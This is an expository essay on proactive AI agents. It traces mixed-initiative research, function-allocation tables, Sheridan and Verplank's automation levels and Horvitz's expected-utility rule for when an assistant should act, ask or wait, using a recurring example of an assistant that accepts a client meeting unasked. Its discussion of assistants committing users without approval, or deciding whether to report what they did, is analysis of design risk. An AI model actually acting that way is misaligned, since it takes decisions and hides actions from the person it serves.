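# Systems that act before being asked: trust and responsibility

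## What it means for a system to take the initiative

A proactive system is a computer system that acts on an anticipated need without an explicit request for that action. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, were building proactive scheduling assistants in the 1990s. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI each released a proactive system to the public as a personal AI agent, a program in which a large language model carries out tasks in a person's email, calendar and other applications. Proactive systems raise two problems that hardly arise with a word processor. Users have to decide how far to trust the system, and it is less obvious who should be held responsible when something goes wrong.

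Suppose Nadia, who works for an architecture firm, has connected an assistant to her email and calendar. On Monday a client, Tom, emails to propose a meeting on Thursday at three. Nadia is at a building site and has not seen the message. The assistant can leave the message for her to find, ask her whether to add the meeting to her calendar, or book the slot and send Tom an acceptance. Her calendar shows Thursday afternoon as free, but she has promised to collect her son from school at three and never wrote it down.

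Companies now sell something close to this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement about the company's personal agents, called dots, includes a plan to let users copy a dot into an email thread so that it can find a time that suits everyone. Those users would be asking for help by copying the dot in, whereas Nadia hasn't asked for any.

### Reactive, mixed-initiative and proactive systems

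A reactive system acts only when a user asks it to. If Nadia types "accept Tom's meeting" and the assistant does so, it has behaved reactively, however sophisticated the software. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start an exchange or a task. A proactive system acts without a request for that specific act. Nadia installed the assistant, connected her accounts and perhaps asked it for a weather forecast an hour ago, but if it then accepts a Thursday meeting with Tom without being asked to, it has behaved proactively.

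*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity in nearly the same way, as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The paper concludes that a system carrying out a request mainly has to do the work correctly, while one acting without a request must also decide whether to act at all, on what, when and how. Even a correctly executed booking can therefore be a mistake if the system chose badly whether or when to make it.

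"Mixed-initiative" and "proactive" can both apply to the same system, since the first describes an arrangement between a person and a machine and the second describes what the machine does. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of robots for work such as search and rescue, Jiang and Arkin use a stricter definition of mixed initiative, which requires each side to have the authority to seize control from the other. They divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count how many of these both sides may seize, from zero to three. In much of what they surveyed, the operator could take over from the robot, but the robot could not take over from the operator. Nadia's assistant would also fail their test, because it may start a booking but has no authority to stop her from cancelling one. The looser definition, on which either side can *start* something, fits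 office assistants better.

### From a geography tutor to personal agents

Jiang and Arkin trace the term to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell used it to describe SCHOLAR, a program that taught students the geography of South America. Teaching programs at the time worked through "frames" that a teacher had typed in beforehand, each with a passage of text, a question and the expected answers. Carbonell instead gave SCHOLAR a network of facts and concepts, which it could use to write its own questions and answer the student's.

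By the late 1990s, computing researchers were divided over how much initiative software should take. Some wanted software agents that would take over users' chores entirely, while others wanted graphical interfaces that left every decision to the user. As a compromise, James Allen, Eric Horvitz and colleagues proposed in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999) that person and program should each contribute what they do best, when it is most useful. In Allen's view, the two could negotiate their roles as they worked. Horvitz wrote about uncertainty, because a program that has to guess what its user wants needs a rule for when a guess is good enough to act on.

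Programs that could take turns with a user in leading a conversation were hard to build. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, attributed the difficulty to the standard design of dialogue systems, a pipeline that takes in the user's words and produces a reply. Apart from asking an opening question, such a system does nothing until the user speaks. Their remedy was a separate component, the task manager, which holds the system's goals and keeps working whether or not a conversation is under way. The dialogue component passes the user's proposals to the task manager, which may accept or reject them. When the task manager needs something from the user, it gives the dialogue component a goal, such as agreeing on a budget, and the dialogue component starts a conversation.

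Suppose a user asks for an LCD projector at nine in the morning and asks again at five. A plain pipeline would presumably order two. A task manager that still has the morning's goal on record can have the dialogue component ask whether the user wants a second projector or forgot the first request.

Muse and dots can take the initiative while the user is away, whereas SCHOLAR did so by asking a question of a student who was sitting in front of it. Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it makes suggestions unprompted, continues longer tasks while the app is closed, and returns to the user with news or a request for approval. OpenAI announced dots on 29 September in *Introducing dots* (2026), describing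 them as "always-on agents". In one of its examples, a dot finds a sales lead overnight.

### Who speaks next and who decides what is done

Early research treated initiative as a single thing that passes back and forth between speakers. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied rules for how conversational control transfers to 1,862 turns of dialogue and found that control moved very differently in advice-giving than in joint tasks. Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, argued that a single thread of control was not enough.

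Their example is a student who wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement and asks an adviser for the instructor's name. The adviser might name Dr Smith. She might point out that the student lacks the prerequisite and cannot take the course. Or she might also recommend another course that would meet the requirement, and suggest sitting in on the language course as well. By raising the prerequisite, the adviser takes the *dialogue initiative*, because she determines what the conversation is now about. She takes the *task initiative* only when she recommends the other course, because she is then proposing what should be done.

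Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled who led the conversation and who led the task in 1,042 turns from a set of planning conversations, in which a "manager" and a partner playing the system worked out how to move freight by rail. The manager led both in 70 per cent of turns, and the system led both in under 4 per cent. In 26 per cent, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task, and the reverse was rare.

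The exact share is uncertain. Two more people labelled a tenth of the material, and agreement among all three coders beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for dialogue initiative but 0.57 for task initiative, below the usual threshold of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is unreliable when one label dominates, as "manager" did here, and they may be right that this explains the low figure. The figure may also be low because it is harder to tell who is deciding than who is talking.

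They also catalogued the cues that invite a partner to take the lead. Some are open requests, such as "Any suggestions?". Others are less direct, such as a silence, a repetition or a bare "okay". A listener can find some cues only by checking the speaker's proposal and discovering that it is impossible, ambiguous or worse than an alternative. Nadia, on her building site, has not invited her assistant to take the lead, and her silence is not a cue. The assistant has to work out any grounds for stepping in from the email, the calendar and what it has stored about her.

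In those conversations, a partner could take over the task only by speaking up, because it could change a plan only by proposing something. Agents with access to people's accounts can act without speaking. If the assistant accepts Tom's invitation without telling Nadia, it takes the task initiative but not the dialogue initiative. At launch, Dots also had more freedom to act than to start conversations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* described agents that worked around the clock for a user and could send that user written messages, but could not start a voice call. Telephone menus have the opposite imbalance. They control every turn of the conversation but, as Ferguson and Allen remark, one can hardly regard them as working with the caller at all.

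Most of the trouble over trust and blame comes from systems taking the initiative on the task itself. An unwanted question takes Nadia a moment to deal with, but an unwanted acceptance leaves her with a commitment to Tom.

### What sets the system off, and how far it goes

Oh and colleagues describe proactive help along five dimensions. Three concern the work and its timing: whether it belongs to the user's current task, how soon the user will need it, and whether the system does it while the user is active or in idle hours. The other two, what triggers the search for something useful and how far the system then goes, matter more for responsibility.

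A search can start from a user's request, from an outside event, or from a review that the system runs on its own. Even a request can lead to an act the user didn't ask for, as when Nadia asks for a summary of her mail and the system also schedules a meeting.

How far the system goes unasked is its *intervention depth*, and Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels. At *prepare*, the system gathers or organises material without showing it to the user or changing anything. At *suggest*, it presents something for the user to review. At *execute*, it acts without further confirmation. Any trigger can lead to any depth:

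| Trigger | Prepare | Suggest | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia asks for a summary of her mail | Checks Thursday against her calendar and keeps the result | Adds an offer to book the meeting | Books it and lists it in the summary |
| Tom's email arrives | Drafts a reply and holds it, unseen | Messages her: "Book Thursday at three?" | Accepts at once |
| A nightly review turns up the unanswered email | Notes two other free slots in case she asks | Raises it with her at breakfast | Accepts overnight |

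Nadia cannot tell whether a silent assistant has done nothing or has written a reply and held it back. OpenAI has built a feature around this kind of unseen work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the company's help page on "proactive research", in which a dot reads permitted sources and saves private notes before anyone makes a request. Its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content through connected apps, or control a browser. The research is therefore only preparation, and the dot's ordinary rules and checks apply to anything it does with the findings.

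Suggestions are the most visible part of these products. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reproduces a promotional image in which Muse points out that Halloween is coming up and offers to order costumes. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* retells a case from OpenAI in which a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared an invoice, got the tester's approval and sent it. The dot was proactive in noticing the missed bill and drafting the invoice, but sending it was by then a requested act.

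One system can work at different depths for different tasks. Oh and colleagues describe a software developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but insists on reviewing any change to the application itself. Meta states that Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, which would keep those actions at *suggest*. Users can also adjust how proactive Muse is in general, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

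### Initiative is neither automation nor autonomy

People often use "proactive" loosely to mean "automatic" or "autonomous". In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they organised partly to clarify these terms. They object that people apply "proactive" to simple reminders and recommendation systems as readily as to software that anticipates a user's goals and acts on them.

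Initiative concerns how a system's work starts, while automation and autonomy describe how it proceeds. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) uses Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, under which a machine is automated if its makers fixed the whole course of execution in advance, and autonomous if that course is determined as it runs, depending on input from its surroundings. A research agent that spends six hours on a question its user typed is highly autonomous but entirely reactive. A calendar program that points out, unasked, that a passport will expire before a planned trip shows initiative with almost no autonomy, since a fixed rule could produce the warning.

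A system can make the first sound, or say the first word, without taking the initiative. An alarm clock is not proactive, because its owner set it to ring at a particular time. A phone that moved the alarm half an hour earlier because the day's first meeting had moved would be taking the initiative, since nobody had asked for the earlier time.

A report that arrives every Monday is reactive, like an alarm clock, because a user can order fifty reports with one instruction. OpenAI draws a similar line in its own product, where a dot's scheduled checks and its proactive research follow different rules, according to Search Engine Journal. But some scheduled tasks are harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes scheduled tasks that can run once, repeat at set times, respond to an event, or monitor for changes. If a user writes "tell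 me if anything important happens with the contract", the system has to judge which emails count. The vaguer the instruction, the more the system chooses for itself what to act on, so for such tasks the difference between reactive and proactive is one of degree.

A learning thermostat takes the initiative in a limited sense, because it acts without a specific request. It might infer from earlier settings that the owner wants 19 degrees at half past six on a Tuesday in March, and turn the heating on. The owner gave it general permission to do this by buying it, but didn't ask for that temperature on that morning. The thermostat also acts without asking for confirmation or starting a conversation. Zargham and colleagues cite a more demanding standard from organisational psychology, in which proactive behaviour starts from the agent itself, looks to the future and aims to change things for the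 better. The thermostat meets little of this standard because it repeats an earlier routine.

Recommendation feeds are hard to classify. Someone who opens a video app has in effect asked to see something, so the feed is reactive, even if the viewer could not have named any item on it. A notification pushed to a locked phone is different because no request preceded it. Whether it acts on an anticipated need depends on what the provider built the ranking to do. The notification fits the definition of "proactive" if the ranking is meant to find what this person would want to know, but not if it is meant to bring the person back to the app, because that need is the provider's.

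### The start-button objection

Calderonio would call the whole vocabulary of initiative misleading, since in his view AI systems do not act at all. He imagines a car factory where people only have to press a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise one from other parts and build a car that works but departs from the blueprint. On Calderonio's account, the robots were executing a program that had been able to adapt from the beginning, not making a decision, and nothing would have happened if no one had pressed the button.

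He considers several replies. A factory that could make any object would be more general, but someone would still have to start it and specify the product. People respond to triggers too, but someone woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed, while the factory, once started, can only run its cycle until it finishes or fails. If a programmer added code that made the machine refuse orders at random, each refusal would express the programmer's will, not the machine's.

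Even if all of this is right, an argument about activation does not undermine the definition of a proactive system, which is about requests. Calderonio himself distinguishes activating a system, which only sets it running, from delegating a specific function to someone. Nadia activated her assistant when she installed it, but that did not amount to asking it to meet Tom. If switching a system on counted as requesting whatever it did afterwards, the improvised car would be as much requested as the standard one, and we could no longer distinguish a machine's requested acts from its unrequested ones.

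The argument does show that saying a machine "takes the initiative" should not imply that it is a first cause. People wrote the program, switched it on and connected the accounts, and Calderonio uses this to argue against the idea that nobody is to blame for what follows. But the factory is a dated comparison for current agents in one respect. Its operator presses the button for every cycle and knows that a car should come out, whereas the user of an always-on agent may switch it on once and leave it running with no fixed end and no specified product.

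### The parties, and four senses of "responsible"

The *user* is the person the system assists, here Nadia. The *provider* is the company that builds or supplies it, as Meta does with Muse. A *deployer* is a person or organisation, other than the provider, that puts the system to work on others. Nadia's firm would be the deployer if it had given the assistant to its staff. The decision to deploy can amount to leaving a setting alone. The version of dots for large companies was off by default at launch, as Search Engine Journal reported, but by December OpenAI had switched the default to on. A *third party* is someone the system affects but who neither uses nor supplies it, such as Tom, or the friends in Meta's example whose dietary restrictions Muse remembers before it sends them dinner invitations.

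Suppose the assistant accepts, and on Thursday Tom sits alone in a meeting room while Nadia is at the school gate. The question of who is responsible can mean several different things.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not one is to blame. The assistant has it, and so does Tom, who proposed three o'clock.

*Moral responsibility* means being a fit target for blame or praise, which philosophers commonly tie to what someone could foresee and control.

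*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position. A human secretary has this kind of responsibility for the diary even when nothing has gone wrong with it.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for an outcome or bear a penalty for it. It can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake.

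## Why dividing tasks in advance stops being enough

Engineers who automate part of a job usually begin by deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Researchers call this *function allocation*. It works well in a control tower, where the designers know before they build anything that aircraft will arrive and have to land one at a time. Nadia's assistant is a harder case, because nobody has told it that answering Tom's email is a task.

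### What people and machines do better

The best-known guide to allocation comes from Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that ten psychologists wrote for the board planning American air traffic equipment. They compared people with the machines of the day:

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
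| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

On a literal reading of the list, the assistant would search the calendar and send the acceptance, and Nadia would decide whether to meet Tom. This division would have prevented the missed meeting. Only Nadia knows about her promise to collect her son, and recalling a relevant fact at the right moment is on the human side of the list.

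Parts of the list are out of date. A language model can recognize that a casually worded email proposes a meeting, which only a person could do in 1951. The psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. By 1962, Fitts thought he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

Another of their remarks matters more for proactive systems. They wrote that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designer built into it, and will try only the kinds of solution the designer planned for. If so, the designer can review everything the machine might do and decide in advance what to allow. The makers of an agent based on a language model can't do this, because they have no complete list of what it might try.

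Fitts and his co-authors also doubted that people should be left to monitor automatic machines, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. Someone who has to take over in an emergency needs to have been following events. Fitts and his co-authors suggested that machines should monitor people instead, and wanted researchers to test their doubts about human monitors in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. The same worry applies to an assistant that acts by itself and relies on its user to catch its mistakes.

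### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list assigns each ability to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, where a person and a computer often share a single task. They described ten ways of sharing it:

| Level | What the computer does | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|---|
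| 1 | Carries out what the person has worked out | Sends the acceptance Nadia wrote |
| 2 | Works out the options | Lists her free slots |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Lists them and recommends Thursday at three |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Proposes only Thursday at three, and leaves the booking to her |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Accepts once she taps "yes" |
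| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Tells her it will accept at noon unless she objects |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Accepts and sends her a note |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it if asked | Accepts, and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report it | Accepts, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides whether the job needs doing, does it if so, and decides whether to report it | Decides whether Tom's email needs an answer at all, and goes on from there |

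At level 6 the system treats silence as consent, which is risky when Nadia is on a building site and hasn't looked at her phone. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells her afterwards, but that determines whether she can correct a mistake before Thursday.

Level 10, the top level, is the only one at which the computer also decides whether there is a job to do; at lower levels, someone or something else has already established that. Later summaries often describe level 10 simply as the computer acting alone and ignoring the person, which leaves out this decision, the part that matters most for a proactive system.

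*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by dividing work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Nadia might let the assistant read her email and compare it with her calendar without restriction, but she would decide whether to accept, and she would send the reply herself.

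The stages also help locate the mistake. The assistant carried out the booking correctly, and its choice was reasonable given its analysis that Thursday was free. The mistake occurred when it acquired its information, because the school run wasn't in the calendar. Sending the acceptance more carefully would not have helped unless that included asking Nadia.

### Automation changes the work

Long before companies sold AI agents, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that dividing tasks between people and machines in advance was a mistake. They criticized lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which the title abbreviates as "MABA-MABA". Such lists treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over a task and everything else stays as it was. They argued that automation instead transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their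 skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how people and machines can get along together.

Nadia's calendar is an example. When she answered her own invitations, she didn't need to write down the school run, because she would remember it when someone proposed Thursday at three. Once the assistant starts accepting invitations, it can book meetings over anything missing from the calendar, so keeping the calendar complete becomes a new job for her. No one assigned her that job, and she may not realise she has it until she misses a meeting with Tom because it clashed with the school run.

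Dekker and Woods show that a division of tasks can't be judged by comparing abilities alone, since the division changes what the person then has to be good at. That doesn't make allocation useless. Parasuraman and his co-authors also held that automation changes human activity, and gave this as a reason to choose carefully what to automate. An engineer can't decide whether to let Nadia's assistant send email just from knowing that the two ought to get along.

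Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) went further towards a method with Coactive Design. Designers using this approach start with how the people and machines in a joint activity depend on one another, and use that to guide which abilities they give the machine and how they build them. They would notice that the assistant needs Nadia's knowledge of her week, that Nadia needs to hear what it has promised on her behalf, and that Tom depends on both of them. An assistant able to book meetings would then need a way to find out about unwritten commitments and a way to report back.

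*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods and colleagues, says that in most joint activities, partners agree tacitly to work together and rely on subtle signals that each is still taking part. Two colleagues arranging a meeting would exchange many such signals, but Nadia, away from her phone, gives her assistant none.

### Direct control or delegation

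At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued opposite sides of the late-1990s dispute over how much initiative software should take. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates.

Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. His group's FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and users narrowed them down by dragging sliders for features such as length. He argued that people who understand what is on the screen and can predict what their actions will do are willing to take responsibility for the results.

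He also doubted that an agent could anticipate everything a person might notice. When his group plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, they saw odd lines that looked like a bug in the program. The lines came from drug arrests in which a whole group of offenders had entered the system on the same day on the same charge.

Maes thought that direct control was not enough because the World Wide Web was vast, disorganised and always changing, most new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. Anyone with too much to do eventually has to delegate. She compared software agents to car mechanics, saying that even with a perfect interface for repairing her engine, she would still want someone else to do it. Her agents would learn a user's interests, keep running while the user did other things, and take the initiative.

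Maes's examples were more cautious than this suggests. Letizia looked ahead on the web, unprompted, for pages its user might like, but it only suggested them. Kasbah could buy and sell second-hand goods on its user's instructions. A seller might tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only towards the end of two months. Maes told a questioner that she had concentrated on applications in which mistakes would do little harm. The debate hardly covered agents that commit their users to a client without being asked.

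By the end of "Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents," Shneiderman and Maes were closer than the title suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software behind the scenes, like the controls that adjust a car's engine, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. She said an agent's interface must provide two things, understanding and control, because users need to understand an agent to trust it.

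Shneiderman and Maes differed most over responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of "autonomous" agents would encourage people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) set out the two positions before the debate. In that paper, Maes described people giving up complete control, along with responsibility for every move the computer makes. In the debate, she said that people should take responsibility for their agents. Her two statements are compatible only if someone can answer for an agent in general without answering for each thing it does.

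Mixed-initiative design was a response to this debate. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* called for combining direct control and automation instead of choosing between them. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a program that did so, LookOut, which added scheduling help to Microsoft's Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want the calendar, and then either waited, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. The user could also start LookOut with a click or dismiss it.

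LookOut had already moved beyond a fixed division of tasks, because the program decided for each message whether to open the calendar itself or leave that to the user. But the user was at the screen, and nothing went into the calendar until the user saved it, so a wrong guess did little harm. When an assistant writes to Tom while Nadia is out, she isn't there to notice a wrong guess or to approve the message before it is sent.

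### The argument from allocation to trust

The history suggests an argument for moving the design problem from allocation to trust:

1. Function allocation requires a list of tasks that the designers know in advance.
2. A proactive system decides for itself which tasks arise, and when.
3. So no division of tasks fixed in advance settles what the system will do.
4. A person who depends on such a system therefore needs grounds to expect that its unrequested choices will be good.
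5. So the design problem becomes one of trust, meaning a person's willingness to depend on a system whose conduct they cannot fully foresee or check.

The argument contains something true, but each step needs qualifying.

Dividing tasks in advance does not require listing each one. Nadia's firm could decide that the assistant may change her calendar and that only she may write to clients. This rule would cover tasks nobody has thought of yet, as long as it is clear which kind of act each one involves. Sometimes it isn't clear, because one act can be of both kinds. In many calendar programs, accepting an invitation both changes the calendar and notifies the sender, so accepting Tom's would fall under both halves of the rule.

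The claim that the system decides which tasks arise is also exaggerated. Tom raised the matter by writing, and the assistant's provider decided what sorts of messages it should look for. The assistant decided only that this message needed an answer now, without Nadia. The claim is closer to the truth when a system finds work that nobody has mentioned, as in OpenAI's story of the dot that noticed a tester's unbilled article.

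A more serious objection is that initiation is itself a function, which designers can allocate like any other by adding "noticing that something needs doing" to the machine's side of the list. Sheridan and Verplank's tenth level, from 1978, does almost exactly this.

The objection is correct, but assigning the decision to initiate settles only who makes it. An employer who puts a new secretary in charge of the diary has fully handed over that job, but still doesn't know whether the secretary will accept a meeting on Thursday at three. The third step should therefore be limited to the claim that a division fixed in advance can settle which choices belong to the system, but not whether it will make them well.

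In this narrower form, the point also applies to some reactive systems. A research agent answering a typed question makes many choices that nobody specified beforehand, so part of what seems to result from a system's initiative actually results from its discretion. But a request gives the user something to check the result against. If Nadia had asked for a meeting with Tom on Friday morning, she could see at once that a Thursday booking was wrong. When she hasn't asked for anything, she has no instruction to compare the booking with and may not know there is anything to check.

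Trust was also a concern before proactive systems. Shneiderman pointed out in 1997 that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what the systems will do. But a pilot who relies on an autopilot to hold a course has chosen the course, whereas Nadia has to rely on the assistant's judgement about what is worth doing, which is harder to test.

### What can take the place of trust

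The fourth step leaves out the ways a designer can make trust less necessary. If the assistant needs Nadia's approval for every message to a client, it can't accept an invitation without her, so she doesn't have to trust its judgement about which ones to accept. If she can reverse what it does, she risks less by letting it try. Reversible actions were part of Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation, and they are just as useful when the software acts first.

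If the assistant often asks for approval, Nadia has to do much of the work she wanted to delegate, and Maes built agents so that people could delegate such work. Nadia can avoid this by approving whole classes of acts in advance, but within each class she is again relying on the assistant's judgement.

Undo works well for a calendar entry, but less well for a message that someone has read. Nadia can cancel on Tom, but he may already have turned down another appointment to see her. Undo also depends on her noticing the mistake in time, and Fitts and his co-authors gave good reasons to doubt that people notice much when their only job is to watch. At levels 8 and 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, she might hear nothing about the booking at all, so she wouldn't know there was anything to undo.

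The last step goes wrong if "a problem of trust" means getting people to trust the system more. A provider could do that by giving the assistant a warm voice and a confident manner, without improving its decisions. Shneiderman warned in the debate that humanlike interfaces deceive users and weaken their sense of responsibility. If an assistant often books the wrong meetings, its users should trust it less, and a design that helps them see this is better than one that reassures them. The system should choose well, and its users should be able to tell how well it chooses.

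With these changes, the argument supports adding trust to the design problem, but not replacing allocation with it. Someone still has to decide which acts the system may carry out and which it must leave to a person, and that decision determines how much trust is needed. The need for trust is greatest when the system can act without approval, the act is hard to reverse and the user isn't watching, as when Nadia's assistant accepts Tom's invitation. Much less trust is needed if the assistant may only make suggestions, but Nadia still has to trust it to flag the right emails, because she won't see a suggestion about any it doesn't flag.

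## When an unrequested act is worth its cost

Nadia's assistant can never be certain that she wants to meet Tom. If it waited for certainty, it would do nothing unasked, so its designers have to decide how good a guess must be before it acts. Horvitz proposed a rule for this in his 1999 paper describing LookOut, and researchers still build on the rule.

### The expected-utility rule

The rule comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A *utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the user. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The system should take the option with the highest expected utility.

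What the system doesn't know is whether the user has a particular goal. Horvitz writes the probability of this as p(G|E), meaning the probability of goal G given evidence E, or p for short. Here G is wanting to meet Tom on Thursday at three, and E is Tom's email, Nadia's calendar and whatever else the assistant has stored about her. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth this much to her:

| | She wants the meeting (p) | She doesn't (1 − p) | Expected utility |
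|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5p |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order is plausible. Accepting has the best outcome if she wants the meeting and the worst if she doesn't. Asking takes a moment of her time either way. If the assistant does nothing, she will find the email in the evening, which is late if she wants the meeting and nearly harmless if she doesn't.

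To find the point at which a bolder option overtakes a more cautious one, let B be what the bolder option gains if she has the goal, and C what it loses if she doesn't. The bolder option is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which happens when p is above this threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

Asking instead of doing nothing gains 0.4 if she wants the meeting and loses 0.2 if she doesn't, so the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Accepting instead of asking gains 0.2 if she wants it and loses 0.7 if she doesn't, so that threshold is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The assistant should therefore do nothing if the probability that she wants the meeting is below 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and accept if it is above 0.78.

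Now suppose that accepting also means paying for a nonrefundable meeting room, so a wrong acceptance is worth −1 instead of 0. (Horvitz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but only the differences between utilities affect the thresholds.) A wrong acceptance is now 1.7 worse than asking, and the threshold rises to 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89. An assistant that puts p at 0.85 in both cases should accept Nadia's invitation if no room is needed but ask her first if one is.

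Even if an estimate of 0.85 is accurate, 15 acceptances in 100 will be unwanted. So the missed meeting with Tom doesn't by itself prove that the assistant decided badly.

The formula can also correct intuitions about risk. *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu's slides for a 2026 university course, discusses the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are all right and calls the emergency services if they don't reply within 60 seconds. The slides describe the threshold for that call as high. If C covers only the wearer, the threshold ought to be low, because the call might save a life and a false alarm is merely embarrassing. A high threshold makes more sense if C includes the time of ambulance crews sent to people who are fine. The lack of a reply is also evidence that the wearer needs help, since an unconscious person can't answer.

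### How LookOut applied the rule

LookOut took its estimate of p from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut compared the classifier's estimate for each opened message with two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the thresholds directly.

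The thresholds could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for opening it, and less annoying on a large screen, which lowers it. The threshold is also lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when help doesn't come.

Horvitz put as much effort into making wrong guesses less disruptive as into avoiding them. If LookOut couldn't work out a day and time from the email, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. If it asked a question and got no answer, its animated character waited for a time that depended on p, the estimated probability that the user wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut also kept learning by storing a message as another example of one about scheduling whenever the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

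LookOut used a separate model to time its offers, because people want to read an email before a system offers to act on it. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut delayed its offers to match these times.

Horvitz's paper does not report testing whether LookOut left its users better off, and Mutlu notes that Microsoft never shipped the system. But its pattern of acting, asking or waiting survived, and Mutlu also finds it in Gmail and Google Maps.

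The rule works differently for a current agent than it did for LookOut. LookOut acted by opening windows, which interrupted the user, so it had a reason to hold back when the user was busy. An agent that accepts an invitation in the background interrupts nobody. Suppose Nadia is up a scaffold, which lowers the value of asking her anything by a further 0.16. At p = 0.6, accepting, asking and doing nothing are then all worth exactly 0.6, and at every other value of p, either accepting or doing nothing is better than asking. The assistant should now accept whenever p is above 0.6, whereas the threshold before was 0.78. The busier she is, the more readily it commits her without checking. This uncomfortable result follows partly from leaving out the obvious option of asking her later.

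### What an interruption costs, and when to wait

To decide whether an interruption is worthwhile, a system needs an estimate of its cost. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe a Microsoft research system called the Notification Platform that estimated this cost in dollars. It used the user's calendar, activity on their devices, sound in the room and a camera that tracked their head position to calculate the probability of each of several states of attention, such as "high-focus solo activity" or "conversation in office". The user's profile gave the cost of each kind of alert in each state, and users could adjust the default costs with sliders. The system multiplied each cost by the probability of its state and added the results to get the expected cost of interrupting at that moment.

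The platform calculated the benefit of an alert as the value of seeing the message now minus the value of seeing it later, when the user would have come across it anyway. It also allowed for the chance that the alert would fail to reach the user.

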